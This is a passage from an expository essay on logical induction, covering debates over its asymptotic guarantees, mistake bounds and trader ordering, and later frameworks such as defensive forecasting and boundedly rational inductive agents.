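Another participant in the thread replied that half of theoretical computer science is asymptotic, including complexity theory and statistical learning theory. They also mentioned David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions, by which Bayesians who agree on what is possible eventually make nearly the same forecasts. Researchers have cited the theorem hundreds of times, although it does not specify how long this takes.

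Theorists still do work of this kind, which suggests that a theory can be worth developing before it specifies when its guarantees take effect. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) study language generation in the limit, a mathematical model for reasoning about generative language models with very few assumptions. An adversary lists strings from a hidden language, and after some finite time an algorithm must start producing new strings that belong to it. Researchers have since asked for more than eventual correctness, such as output that covers a substantial share of the language.

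Statistical learning theory is a less helpful example for this defence, because its central results give numbers. Suppose a learner has a million hypotheses, one of which is exactly right, and picks any hypothesis that fits all its examples. By a standard formula, ln(1,000,000/0.05)/0.01, or about 1,700, random examples are enough for an error rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The bound may be pessimistic, but anyone can calculate it before collecting data. No such formula can exist for the prices of all provable statements in a logical inductor.

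The critic whose objections the thread discusses illustrated the difference with two ways of solving an equation. Newton's method for finding the square root of 2, starting from 1.5, gives 1.4167 after one step and 1.414216 after two. Another method is to try every fraction in some arbitrary order and keep the best one so far. It also converges, because some fraction is as close to the root as anyone could want, but the list might begin with a billion fractions larger than 1,000. Both methods can be proved to converge, but that gives no reason to think the second will ever be useful.

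The defender answered that convergence is trivial to prove for the list of fractions, whereas in logical induction it was hard to show that convergence was even possible. This is the main reason to read the 2016 paper as an existence proof, since nobody had previously shown that one computable reasoner could have all these properties at once. The defender agreed that resistance to exploitation is too weak by itself, but saw it as a necessary step towards stronger properties. They expected the construction to have some of these, just as Bayesian inference does more than make opinions merge.

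They also cared more about forecasting a stream of observations than about formal logic. Forecasting avoids part of the difficulty, because the observations arrive on schedule and a forecaster never waits for a proof that may not exist. The critic replied that the lack of finite-time guarantees matters even more in forecasting. Both could accept the existence proof, but it doesn't establish whether algorithms that satisfy the criterion work well in any realistic amount of time.

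### Prices that are still far from their limits

The theorems on timely learning concern prices before convergence, so they might seem to escape the objection. The price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" converges to $0 or $1, but someone betting on that digit can use the day-n price of about 10 cents without waiting. The participant who stressed the missing deadline acknowledged that the theorems describe interesting ways for a price to be reasonable before it converges.

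They also identified the difficulty that these theorems hold only "eventually", in the same sense as the convergence theorem. The theorems would still hold if the inductor's beliefs were nonsense for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, because timely learning may start after any finite number of days.

No computable function gives a general date for timely learning either. The theorem about learning patterns of provable statements covers every list of theorems that an efficient program can produce, including a list that repeats one theorem φ forever. For that list, timely learning means that the price of φ tends to $1. Suppose a program could take any list and a margin ε, and return a day by which the market would have learned the pattern if every item were a theorem. Given the list that repeats φ, it would return f(φ, ε), which no program can compute.

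Logical induction learns patterns ahead of proof, unlike cruder methods such as pricing every statement at 50 cents until it is proved or disproved. But the theorems do not give a date by which the logical inductor must be better.

### What the final prices can be

Even waiting forever would not always give a uniquely correct probability. All logical inductors over the same axioms agree in the limit on provable and refutable statements, but they can differ greatly on statements the axioms cannot settle.

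This is easiest to study with a version of the theory that Garrabrant defined in *universal inductors*. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s and starts with no theorems. Each bit can stand for a basic statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Conditioning on more and more theorems turns a universal inductor into a logical inductor over any consistent set of axioms.

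A small change to LIA can set the final price of an unsettled statement φ to almost any chosen value. For a price of 30 cents, the change is to add a trader that buys φ below 30 cents and sells it above, with orders that shrink to zero as the price approaches 30 cents. If the trader buys a share at 20 cents, it gains 80 cents if φ is true and loses 20 cents if φ is false. Weighting these outcomes by 30 and 70 per cent gives an average gain of 10 cents. Every trade at a price other than 30 cents adds to the trader's average gain.

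MarketMaker keeps the combined trader's gains below $1, and the ordinary traders can lose at most $2, so the new trader can never gain more than $3 whether φ is true or false. Its weighted average gain therefore cannot keep growing, so the price must converge to 30 cents. Since that average never falls below zero, the trader's losses can't exceed $7. They therefore can't offset another trader's unlimited profits, and the altered market is still a logical inductor.

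The same method works for any finite set of mutually exclusive possibilities that the axioms leave open, with any positive fractions that add up to 1. One logical inductor's probability for the consistency of Peano arithmetic can end up at one in a million, and another's at 999,999 in a million. But no universal inductor can end with a positive probability for a particular infinite string unless some program can produce that string by guessing each bit and revising each guess only finitely often. Garrabrant also asked whether the final probabilities of any two universal inductors always stay within a constant factor of each other. If they did, the choice of inductor would matter less, although the constant could be very large.

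The final prices are also hard for the market to predict. The self-trust theorems concern prices on later days that a program can specify, but the limiting prices need not be computable. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether there is a logical inductor whose current prices always approach its expectations of its final prices. This property is not automatic, as shown by a version of LIA with an added rule that sets all prices to zero forever if the axioms ever turn out to be inconsistent. The axioms are consistent, so the rule never takes effect, but they cannot prove their own consistency. The price of a trivial truth therefore tends to $1, while the market's expectation of that truth's final price tends to its probability that the axioms are consistent, which is less than $1.

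The limit of a logical inductor is not itself a logical inductor. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post by a writer known as Diffractor, proves that a trader can exploit any market whose prices never change. There is an endless series of yes-or-no questions that the axioms cannot settle, even given the answers to earlier ones. The first 20 have 2²⁰ possible combinations of answers, and the prices of these combinations must add up to $1, so the cheapest costs at most about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

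The trader works through all such statements in turn. Each day it buys $1 worth of shares in one statement, and the next day it sells them for what they cost. It never risks more than $1. When it reaches the cheapest set of 20 answers, its $1 buys at least a million shares, worth at least $1 million in some plausible world. Its possible profit keeps growing as the sets get longer, so the trader exploits the market.

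Diffractor took this as a sign that the criterion is too strong, since it restricts how prices approach the limit and excludes the limit itself, and suggested two weaker definitions of exploitation. One would count unlimited profits only if they occurred across a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require a trader's wealth to grow towards infinity, not just reach higher and higher temporary peaks. A commenter sketched a proof that the second change would not help. A trader could spend 50 cents, then 25 cents, then 12.5 cents and so on, each time buying a longer combination of statements that is cheap enough for the money to buy at least one share. If all the statements were true, the trader could keep the shares and its wealth would grow towards infinity.

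Averaging two logical inductors can also violate the logical induction criterion. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* considers statements that look like coin tosses to polynomial-time traders but that a slower computation can settle. An ordinary logical inductor prices them all near 50 cents. One built to resist more powerful traders prices the true ones near $1 and the false ones near zero. The average of the two markets is near 75 cents for true statements and 25 cents for false ones. A trader can therefore tell from the price which statements are true, buy those, sell the false ones, and make about 25 cents a share indefinitely.

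In a later discussion, Demski called Diffractor's result puzzling but far from damning, and pointed out that logical inductors do come to trust their later opinions more than their current ones. Demski also described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that allows constant prices. As Demski recalled the theorem, for which Sam Eisenstat had done most of the proof, any single method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. The weaker criterion would then admit new methods only if they were tailored to a particular deductive process and relied on knowing the theorems in advance instead of learning.

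## Guarantees that hold for one trader at a time

The blogger nostalgebraist, known as Rob in the 2017 thread on MIRI's research forum, made the comparison between Newton's method and trying fractions in an arbitrary order. He had posted an essay about logical induction on Tumblr, and Tarn Fletcher linked to it on the forum because nostalgebraist was wary of logging in through Facebook. Nostalgebraist later did so and defended the essay himself.

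He accepted the theorems and agreed that logical uncertainty exposes a real gap in ordinary probability theory. His central objection, which doesn't depend on how fast LIA runs, was that resistance to exploitation is too weak a requirement. The definition of exploitation distinguishes only between finite and infinite profits. If a trader profits from a pricing error, the criterion guarantees a limit on its profits but not on how long the market takes to correct the error.

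Part of the essay discussed the 2016 paper's informal arguments, such as its comparison of traders to ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models. One of the paper's defenders agreed that this comparison was confusing. Vanessa Kosoy, who had defended logical induction as an existence proof, was not interested in the informal arguments and wanted to discuss the equations.

### One date for each property, or one date for all

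Nostalgebraist's main objection uses a distinction from mathematical analysis. Suppose a theory guarantees infinitely many good properties, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

- Pointwise convergence: for every property k and margin ε, there is a day N(k, ε) after which property k holds to within ε.
- Uniform convergence: for every margin ε, there is a day N(ε) after which all the properties hold to within ε.

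If there are finitely many properties and each eventually takes hold, there is a day from which they all hold. For example, if three properties take hold on days 1,000, 5,000 and 2,000,000, all three hold from day 2,000,000. With infinitely many properties, there may be no such day. If property k fails completely until day k and holds perfectly afterwards, every property eventually takes hold, but on any given day infinitely many are still failing completely.

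LIA can behave this way. Suppose the deductive process has already proved φ, and trader k is the first on the list to mention it. Its strategy is to buy one share of φ every day, and no other trader is placing orders. Until day k the price is zero, because LIA prices at zero every statement that its active traders do not mention. The copies of trader k have a total weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so when it joins, the combined trader orders 2⁻ᵏ shares. MarketMaker may let the combined trader gain up to 2⁻ᵏ dollars that day, so it can leave the price at zero. This limit halves each day, so the price must be at least 50 cents the next day, at least 75 cents the day after that, and above 99.9 cents ten days after the trader joined.

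The market corrects this error quickly once the trader arrives, but that can happen on any day k, however late. Every logical inductor over strong axioms has this problem, because a single date by which it had corrected such errors for all provable and refutable statements would be a computable deadline of the kind that the halting problem rules out.

Nostalgebraist applied the same reasoning to everything in the 2016 paper. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a property by describing a trader that would exploit any market without it. Checking whether the property holds today to within, say, ten cents would require knowing whether that trader has joined yet and how far the market has adjusted to it, and the criterion specifies neither. On day n, TradingFirm has admitted n traders from an infinite list, so all but finitely many have not yet affected any price.

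Fletcher thought this was the most interesting part of the essay, and pointed out its consequence for learning ahead of proof. For any one efficiently computable sequence of theorems, there is a day after which the nth theorem always costs at least 99 cents on day n, but for an infinite collection of such sequences, there may be no single day after which this is true of them all.

### A list in arbitrary order

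How much this matters depends on how long a useful trader has to wait, which the 2016 construction does not specify because it does not fix the order of the list. Nostalgebraist compared LIA to an author-bot that generates every possible string of characters in some arbitrary order, and so will eventually write a great novel but is not worth waiting for.

He also proposed a thought experiment in which LIA is changed to stop adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3, which is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The proof that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market would then fail, because it requires every such trader to join eventually. Yet the altered program would produce exactly the same prices throughout his lifetime.

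He concluded that LIA has two separate parts. One is a method for combining traders and pricing against the mixture, which might turn out to be useful. The other is a device for getting through an infinite list. All the theorems depend on this device, but it has no observable effect. He said that if he had seen the construction before the theorems, the theorems would not have changed how optimistic he was about it.

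Kosoy replied that stopping at trader N does no disproportionate harm, because the shortened market still resists the first N traders. The proof that prices converge illustrates her point. It uses a separate trader for each pair of price levels, so full convergence of even one price requires infinitely many traders. But 99 traders, each centred on a different whole-cent price with its buying and selling prices one cent apart, are enough to keep the price of φ from forever swinging across a range of more than two cents. A finite list therefore gives approximate convergence, which becomes finer as the list grows.

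Nostalgebraist answered that the published theorems assume all the traders. With a finite list, he argued, someone would have to work out again which properties still hold, and these would be only finitely many out of infinitely many. Some of the proofs support his point. To show that the price of a theorem tends to $1, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that it settles lower and use a trader that starts buying after some day s, chosen so that the price stays too low from then on. The number s is part of the trader's program, and nobody knows it in advance, so nobody can check that this trader is on a finite list. Someone would have to design a replacement that works without s, which is easy in this case.

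Kosoy's reply does not refute the thought experiment. A market that quotes nonsense prices for its first 10¹⁰⁰ days satisfies the logical induction criterion. There is no proof that the shortened LIA satisfies it, even though its prices match the original's for longer than anyone will live. The criterion is therefore the wrong way to choose between these two markets for someone who wants good prices this century.

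### Traders with the answers built in

The participant who had called fixed points really hard to find agreed that the guarantees are pointwise, but thought it unreasonable to ask for more. A uniform guarantee might be that for every ε there is a day after which no trader can multiply its wealth by more than 1 + ε. No market can guarantee this, because a trader's program may contain facts that are hard to compute.

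A market that cannot compute six consecutive digits of π at some very distant position should price each of the million possibilities at about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Suppose one trader has the right six digits written into its program. It spends $1 on a million shares, and when someone computes the digits, it has $1 million. Such a trader exists for every position, and longer blocks of digits yield larger profits, so there is never a day after which all traders are harmless.

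One in a million was the right price given what the market could compute, so the participant objected to the essay's treatment of a trader's profit as a mistake by the market. A trader can profit whenever prices do not yet reflect everything that the deductive process will later list, and requiring them to reflect all of that in advance is a very demanding standard.

Kosoy thought that convergence neither could nor should be uniform, and her argument does not depend on markets. Suppose one hypothesis is that a program always outputs 0, and another is that it outputs 0 for the first billion inputs and 1 from then on. No method that learns from the outputs can tell these hypotheses apart until it has seen more than a billion of them. A Bayesian's rate of learning also varies. It is fast if the correct hypothesis had a high prior probability and slow if it had a low one. People also take longer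 to notice a complicated pattern than a simple one.

Defenders also argued that resisting a single trader can be a strong guarantee. One efficiently computable trader can enforce statistical patterns, look for proofs by several strategies and correct prices across a set of statements that grows every day. Suppose that on day n it examines n² pairs of statements that the deductive process has shown to be incompatible. If a pair is priced at 60 and 50 cents, the total is 10 cents too high. For each share of both that the trader sells, it receives $1.10 and will owe at most $1. If it sells a number of shares equal to the excess in dollars, here a tenth of a share of each, it is certain to gain 1 cent. If an excess of at least 10 cents, or any other fixed amount, appeared on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would be unlimited. A market that resists this one trader must therefore make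 the largest excess among all the pairs examined each day shrink to zero over time.

Nostalgebraist thought the impossibility of a uniform bound counted against the framework. The paper had introduced efficiently computable traders itself, rather than proving new theorems about an established notion, so its choice of them was open to criticism. He suspected that a framework that permits only a guarantee that is too weak, and rules out the obvious stronger one, describes the problem at the wrong level of "resolution".

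The impossibility arguments are correct for the class of all efficiently computable traders, which includes every trader with a lucky fact in its program. Statistical learning theory gets uniform guarantees by using a smaller class. The formula that gave about 1,700 examples for a million hypotheses covers all the hypotheses at once. A market could offer a similar guarantee for a restricted set of traders, but someone would have to decide which traders matter, because the criterion treats them all alike.

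### A limit on what each trader can win

The same participant offered a mistake bound as a substitute for a uniform date. In learning theory, a mistake bound limits how many errors a learner makes in total, but not when they occur. In a simple example, there are a million forecasters, one of whom is always right. The learner follows the majority and drops every forecaster who errs. Each mistake by the learner removes at least half of the remaining forecasters, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, whether they fall in the first month or over a thousand years.

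For a market, the counterpart is a separate limit on how much each trader can ever win. The participant said that LIA has such limits and that they follow from the proofs in the 2016 paper, although the paper does not make them explicit. Two of the lemmas that Garrabrant and colleagues use to build LIA are enough to prove this. The proof starts with trader k and its copy with a budget of b dollars.

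1. MarketMaker lets the combined trader gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain therefore stays below $1 in every world.
2. The copy's weight in the combined trader is 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2. The combined gain is therefore at least 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ times the copy's winnings, minus $2.

Putting these together gives

2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ × winnings − 2 < 1, so winnings < 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars.

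This limit holds on every day and in every plausible world. If the trader's losses always stay below b dollars, Budgeter never changes its trades, so the limit applies to the trader itself from the day it joins. The first trader on the list, with a budget of $1, has winnings that stay below $12. For trader 50, with a budget of $10, the limit is 3 × 2⁶⁰ dollars, or about $3.5 × 10¹⁸.

A limit of that size looks worthless. Suppose trader 50 works through a list of theorems, buys one share in the next theorem whenever it costs 50 cents or less, and waits for the proof. This takes a budget of only $1, so the trader's winnings must stay below about $6.8 × 10¹⁵. Each purchase earns at least 50 cents, so the limit allows more than 10¹⁶ such purchases.

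The limit is much more informative if the trader reinvests its winnings. A trader that starts with $1 and stakes everything each time at least doubles its money with every correct purchase at 50 cents or less. Budgeter shuts down a copy that has lost its whole budget in some plausible world, so the limit has to be applied to the copy with a $2 budget. If the trader is number k, that copy's winnings stay below 3 × 2ᵏ⁺² dollars. After m doublings it has won at least 2ᵐ − 1 dollars, so m is at most k + 3. The market can therefore offer trader number 50 at most 53 such purchases.

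This guarantee holds for LIA at finite times, so it answers the charge that LIA has no such guarantees. Its weakness, which matters most in mathematics, is that a trader's money is tied up while it waits for a proof, so it cannot profit from other underpriced theorems. The limit therefore applies to rounds of betting, and if one proof takes a million market days to appear, the market may misprice a great many theorems within one round. Forecasting avoids this delay when the outcome arrives the next day. Kosoy gave a similar bound for the forecaster in her own paper and described it as a bound on mistakes, not on the time to convergence.

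The mistake bound comes from how LIA works and does not follow from the logical induction criterion. Under the criterion, every trader with bounded losses has a finite limit on its winnings, but that limit can be arbitrarily large because the market may begin with any finite run of nonsense. The mistake bound therefore supports the defenders' belief that LIA has stronger properties than the criterion guarantees. It also supports nostalgebraist's claim that he can learn nothing about a program's behaviour at finite times from knowing that it is a logical inductor.

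### Which traders should come first

Because the limit grows with k, its value depends on the order of the list. Kosoy compared this to structural risk minimisation, a method for choosing how complicated a model should be. A polynomial of degree 19 can pass through 20 data points and still predict the next one badly. The method arranges candidate models in nested classes, such as polynomials of degree up to 1, up to 2, and so on. For each class, it adds the error on the data to a penalty for the richness of the class, then picks the class with the lowest total. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can sort into two groups in every possible way.

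Nostalgebraist thought the comparison favoured his side. A learner with unlimited data could take the classes in any order and still reach the best one eventually. With limited data the order is crucial, and VC dimension provides a good one, whereas LIA's order is arbitrary.

Kosoy replied that the usual order is not special. When each class contains the one before, the VC dimension never decreases, whatever the classes are. One could number a set of hypotheses at random and let class n contain the first n. The method favours low-degree polynomials because people put them first, and it works because most functions in the real world are fairly smooth. One could likewise order LIA's traders by program length, on the usual principle that simple patterns matter more than complicated ones.

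Nostalgebraist objected that in Vladimir Vapnik's 1998 textbook the preference for simplicity follows from the mathematics. Vapnik splits the true error into the error on the data and a term that depends on VC dimension, and introduces the method for samples so small that the second term matters. Both points are correct. The mathematics determines how large the penalty for a rich class should be, and the user decides which hypotheses go into the small classes, based on expectations about the world.

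LIA has a much larger penalty for being far down the list than learning from random examples does. By the formula for learning from random examples, a lone hypothesis needs about 300 examples, and a million hypotheses need about 1,700. In LIA, a trader that reinvests can double its money up to 4 times if it is first on the list and up to 1,000,003 times if it is millionth, because the weight of 2⁻ᵏ halves with every step down the list.

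Kosoy's proposal was to give each trader a weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits, as Solomonoff induction does with hypotheses. A 20-bit program is very short, but in a list sorted by length there may be about a million programs before it. The two kinds of weighting then treat it very differently:

| | Weight by place on the list | Weight by program length |
|---|---|---|
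| Weight of the trader | 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ | 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million |
| Most it can win with a $1 budget | about $6 × 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ | about $6.3 million |
| Most times it can double its money | 1,000,003 | 23 |

The weights must add up to at most 1, which programmers can ensure by using a language in which no program is the beginning of another. The proof that LIA is a logical inductor then works as before. The improvement does not require sorting by length. Weights of 1/(k(k+1)) also add up to 1, and with them a trader in place one million could double its money at most 43 times. The steep weights in the 2016 paper weaken the limit much more than an arbitrary order does.

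Program length still gives the more useful rule, because the limit then depends on the trader and not on which traders come before it. A trader whose strategy takes 800 bits to write down, about 100 characters of ordinary text, could double its money at most 803 times. Nostalgebraist wondered whether a computer could order traders this way. Kosoy pointed out that it can, provided every program has a time limit, as LIA's traders do.

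Kosoy was less sure how much the result would depend on the programming language. A translator from one language to another might take 1,000 bits, so a 20-bit trader in the first could need 1,020 bits in the second, and its maximum number of doublings would rise from 23 to 1,023. In Solomonoff induction, changing the language alters the weights by at most a constant factor, but she did not know whether different languages would lead to similar logical inductors. Translation also changes how long a program runs, which matters when programs have time limits.

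Better weights do not bring a trader into the market any sooner. Garrabrant and colleagues do not let trader k trade before day k, so a 20-bit trader at position one million in the list would still wait until day 1,000,000. The rule could be changed to admit all programs of up to n bits on day n. The 20-bit trader would then join on day 20, along with up to a million others. LIA is already far too slow on day 20 with 20 traders, so this change would save market days but add an enormous amount of computing time.

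### What a good ordering would owe to the criterion

By the end of the exchange, Kosoy and nostalgebraist were close to agreement. Nostalgebraist told Kosoy that results for some particular good ordering of traders would determine whether methods like LIA were useful in practice. If the order is unspecified, a theorem has to hold even for lists that fill the early places with nonsense, so it can't guarantee much about early prices. He was not necessarily pessimistic about a faster version of LIA with a sensible order, and thought that combining many traders into one might well lead to practical algorithms.

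But he expected any such success to come from the order of the traders and the way the algorithm combines them. The logical induction criterion would explain little of it, since a bad ordering also satisfies the criterion. The figures for the 20-bit trader are consistent with this. Both columns of the table describe logical inductors, so a market can satisfy the criterion whether it gives a trader 23 chances to double its money or a million.

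He thought the criterion might serve as a sanity check at most, and he doubted even that. A fast algorithm might have to accept the failures that the criterion forbids. For example, a program might save time by leaving every statement of more than a million symbols at a price of zero. A trader could then keep buying long theorems for nothing and make unlimited profits. The program would fail the criterion, but someone who only asked it about shorter statements would never notice.

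## Attempts at versions with finite-time guarantees

Later researchers mostly changed the problem to make finite-time guarantees possible, rather than looking for the good ordering of traders that nostalgebraist had in mind. Some of their methods have calculable error rates, and some run quickly on an ordinary computer. But each gives up something central to a logical inductor, usually the ability to assign a probability to any mathematical statement or to learn patterns ahead of proof.

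*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, noted that the theory of logical inductors gave no effective estimate of how much computation a task would need, and suggested improving it in this respect. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents the 2016 theory as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

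### Forecasting from partial rules

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) applied the market idea to predicting sequences of observations. Its forecaster starts from a list of incomplete models, rules that fix some features of a sequence and leave the rest open. In the main example, every second bit in a stream repeats the bit before it, and the other bits can be anything. Another rule might require that each of three possible observations always has a probability of at least 10 per cent, which is true of any process seen through a faulty sensor that reports one of the three at random 30 per cent of the time. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

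If the true process satisfies a model on the list, the forecasts converge to that model with probability 1. In the repeated-bits example, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that each pair will match, even if an adversary chooses the free bits after seeing the forecasts. Gamblers have the same role as LIA's traders, and the forecaster picks a distribution at which their combined bets cannot make a profit. The gamblers in the proof bet only when their expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. They wait until earlier bets are nearly settled before making new ones, so they do not run out of money.

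This avoids the problem of proofs that never arrive, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy left computing time out of the analysis. Her forecaster is in one respect further from practice than LIA, because the proof gives no program that computes its forecasts. Each forecast is a probability distribution over all infinite sequences, which the proof obtains from a fixed-point theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces. The theory also has no deductive process, so it does not cover the relations between theorems and undecided statements.

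*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) gives upper bounds on the convergence rate for this kind of problem, but for versions of Solomonoff induction. If a program of k bits generates a whole sequence, a standard result limits the total error of Solomonoff induction to about 0.69k plus a constant. The 2026 paper considers sequences in which a computable pattern fixes only some of the bits, as in Kosoy's example. An earlier proof that the predictions converge on those bits relied on an unpublished argument and gave no rate.

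A month later, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) bounded the expected total squared error for incomplete models that restrict probabilities to computable intervals. Both papers give rates for predictors that nobody can run. The second paper's predictor relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself.

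### Setting one price at a time

Kosoy noted that similar ideas had appeared in defensive forecasting, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed in 2005. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes fast versions with explicit error rates. The forecaster predicts a series of outcomes, each 0 or 1, and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Like LIA, the forecaster chooses a price at which a particular bettor cannot win.

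Suppose the aim is for the forecasts to be right on average. Call each outcome minus its forecast an error, and let S be the sum of the errors so far. The bettor orders S shares that each pay $1 if the next outcome is 1, or sells shares if S is negative. At price p, the bettor gains S·(y − p) when the outcome is y, and the total error changes as follows:

new S² = S² + 2·S·(y − p) + (y − p)².

The middle term is twice the bettor's gain. If the forecaster keeps that gain at or below zero, S² grows by at most 1 per round, so after T rounds the average error is at most 1/√T. After 10,000 rounds, the average forecast is within 0.01 of the true frequency, whatever the outcomes were.

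This bettor orders the same number of shares at every price, so the forecasts are always 0 or 1. A second test, that errors should not depend on how high the forecast was, leads to forecasts in between. Let A be the sum of the errors and B the sum of the errors after multiplying each by its own forecast. The bettor now orders A + B·p shares at price p. With a first forecast of 0.5 and outcomes of 1, 0 and 1, the calculation runs as follows:

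| Round | A | B | Shares ordered at price p | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 + 0.25p | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 − 0.75p | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 − 0.75p | 2/3 | |

In round 2 the bettor buys at every price, so the forecaster sets the price at $1, where buying cannot make a profit. In round 3 the bettor sells at every price, so the forecaster sets the price at zero. In round 4 the bettor buys below 2/3, sells above 2/3, and orders nothing at 2/3.

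The same method works for any order that varies continuously with the price. The forecaster checks the prices $1 and $0, and if neither works, the order must cross zero somewhere between them. A defensive forecaster can find that price by repeated halving because it has only one open outcome. Halving fails for LIA, which has to price many statements together and so needs a high-dimensional fixed point.

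Each added test takes little computing time, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of tests. After T rounds, the vector of average errors on all the tests has length at most M/√T, where M is the greatest possible length of the vector of test values. In the example M is √2, so after 10,000 rounds neither average error exceeds about 0.014. The guarantee is uniform because the same date applies to every test, but that date gets later as tests are added. With a million tests whose values can all reach 1 at once, M is 1,000, and the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 only after 10 billion rounds.

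Perdomo and Recht derive other guarantees in the same way. One compares the forecasts with the best linear rule chosen in hindsight. If the inputs and the rule's weights both have length at most 1, the forecaster's average squared error after a million rounds is at most about 0.01 higher than that rule's. They also prove that the forecasts become approximately calibrated at a known rate for any series of outcomes, while the 2016 paper proves calibration only in the limit and under certain conditions.

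The guarantees cover only the chosen tests. If the only test is the average error, and the forecast is 0 whenever the errors sum to zero, the forecaster always predicts that the last outcome will repeat. When the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, it forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1, which is wrong every time even though the average is right. The linear guarantee has the same weakness, because the best linear rule may predict badly.

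The objections about speed and deadlines do not apply to defensive forecasting when outcomes arrive on schedule. In mathematics, it suits questions whose answers become known before the next forecast is due. It does not keep a growing set of undecided statements consistent with one another, and it would have no error to correct on a conjecture that nobody ever settles.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

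Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, developed a theory of decisions instead of probabilities. An agent faces a series of choices and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each option it takes. It never needs to learn what the other options would have paid. Before each reward, it also states an estimate of how much it will receive. A hypothesis has the same form, recommending an option and promising a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

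1. It does not overestimate. For any margin ε, the average of its estimates minus its rewards eventually stays below ε.
2. It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendations infinitely often. The hypothesis's record, the sum of rewards minus promises over the tests, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

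For example, suppose that in round t the agent can take either a certain payment x, which varies by round, or the value of the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. A hypothesis that recommends the payment and promises x always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its estimate is eventually always at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so its estimate must eventually stay at or above 0.49 too. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must actually earn about the larger of x and 0.5. It can do this only if, in nearly all rounds, it takes the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5, so it handles its logical uncertainty correctly without stating a probability for any digit.

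Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that bids 0.3 and receives 1 gains 0.7. Hypotheses that promise too much lose wealth until they can no longer win. Every hypothesis also receives a small regular allowance, which guarantees the agent eventually tests it again.

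This algorithm needs far less computation than LIA. In each round, the agent runs the hypotheses that have joined so far, finds the highest bid and updates their wealth. If each hypothesis takes time of order g(t) in round t, the agent takes time of order g(t)·q(t), where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that this running time is nearly the best possible. Except in trivial cases, no BRIA can run in time of order g(t), because a hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. But if q grows slowly, new hypotheses join slowly, and a useful one may not join for a very long time.

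The auction also handles some forms of self-reference. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that correctly predicted its own choice would always have reason to switch. A BRIA learns to choose the first option almost always, since a hypothesis that promises 0.5 for that option is always correct.

The criterion is still asymptotic, and Oesterheld and colleagues say their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. They think no theory of this kind could tell people in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. But the auction has some finite-time guarantees that the criterion lacks, just as LIA has a mistake bound. Their proof shows that average overestimation after T rounds is at most the total allowance given out, divided by T. With their example allowance of 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round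 n, this bound is about 0.012 after 1,000 rounds.

The construction also implies a deadline for any hypothesis that always earns at least what it promises. Such a hypothesis never loses wealth, so once its allowances add up to 1, it can always bid its full promise. From then on, the agent's estimate is never below that promise. The length of the wait depends heavily on the allowance, as a comparison with a more generous one shows:

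| | Allowance 1/(n·i²) | Allowance 1/(√n·i²) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds until the tenth hypothesis has received 1 | about 1.5 × 10⁴³ | about 2,600 |
| Limit on average overestimation after a million rounds | about 0.00002 | about 0.003 |

Both allowances satisfy the conditions of the proof. With the more generous one, if following the tenth hypothesis always earns the agent at least 0.5, the agent's average reward over the first million rounds is at least 0.495. Nostalgebraist's objection therefore applies to the criterion much more than to a well-designed auction. The deadline still depends on the hypothesis's place on the list, and there is no deadline for hypotheses whose rewards are right only on average, such as the one about π.

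A BRIA estimates only the reward for its own choice and has no coherent set of beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could give it coherence properties like those of logical induction. A BRIA also learns only from rewards it receives, so it learns nothing from a decision that depends on an unproved statement until the reward arrives. The theory is still more than a simplified logical inductor, because an agent that uses an inductor's probabilities to maximise expected reward runs into trouble over what would have happened if it had acted differently.

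### Estimates based on arguments

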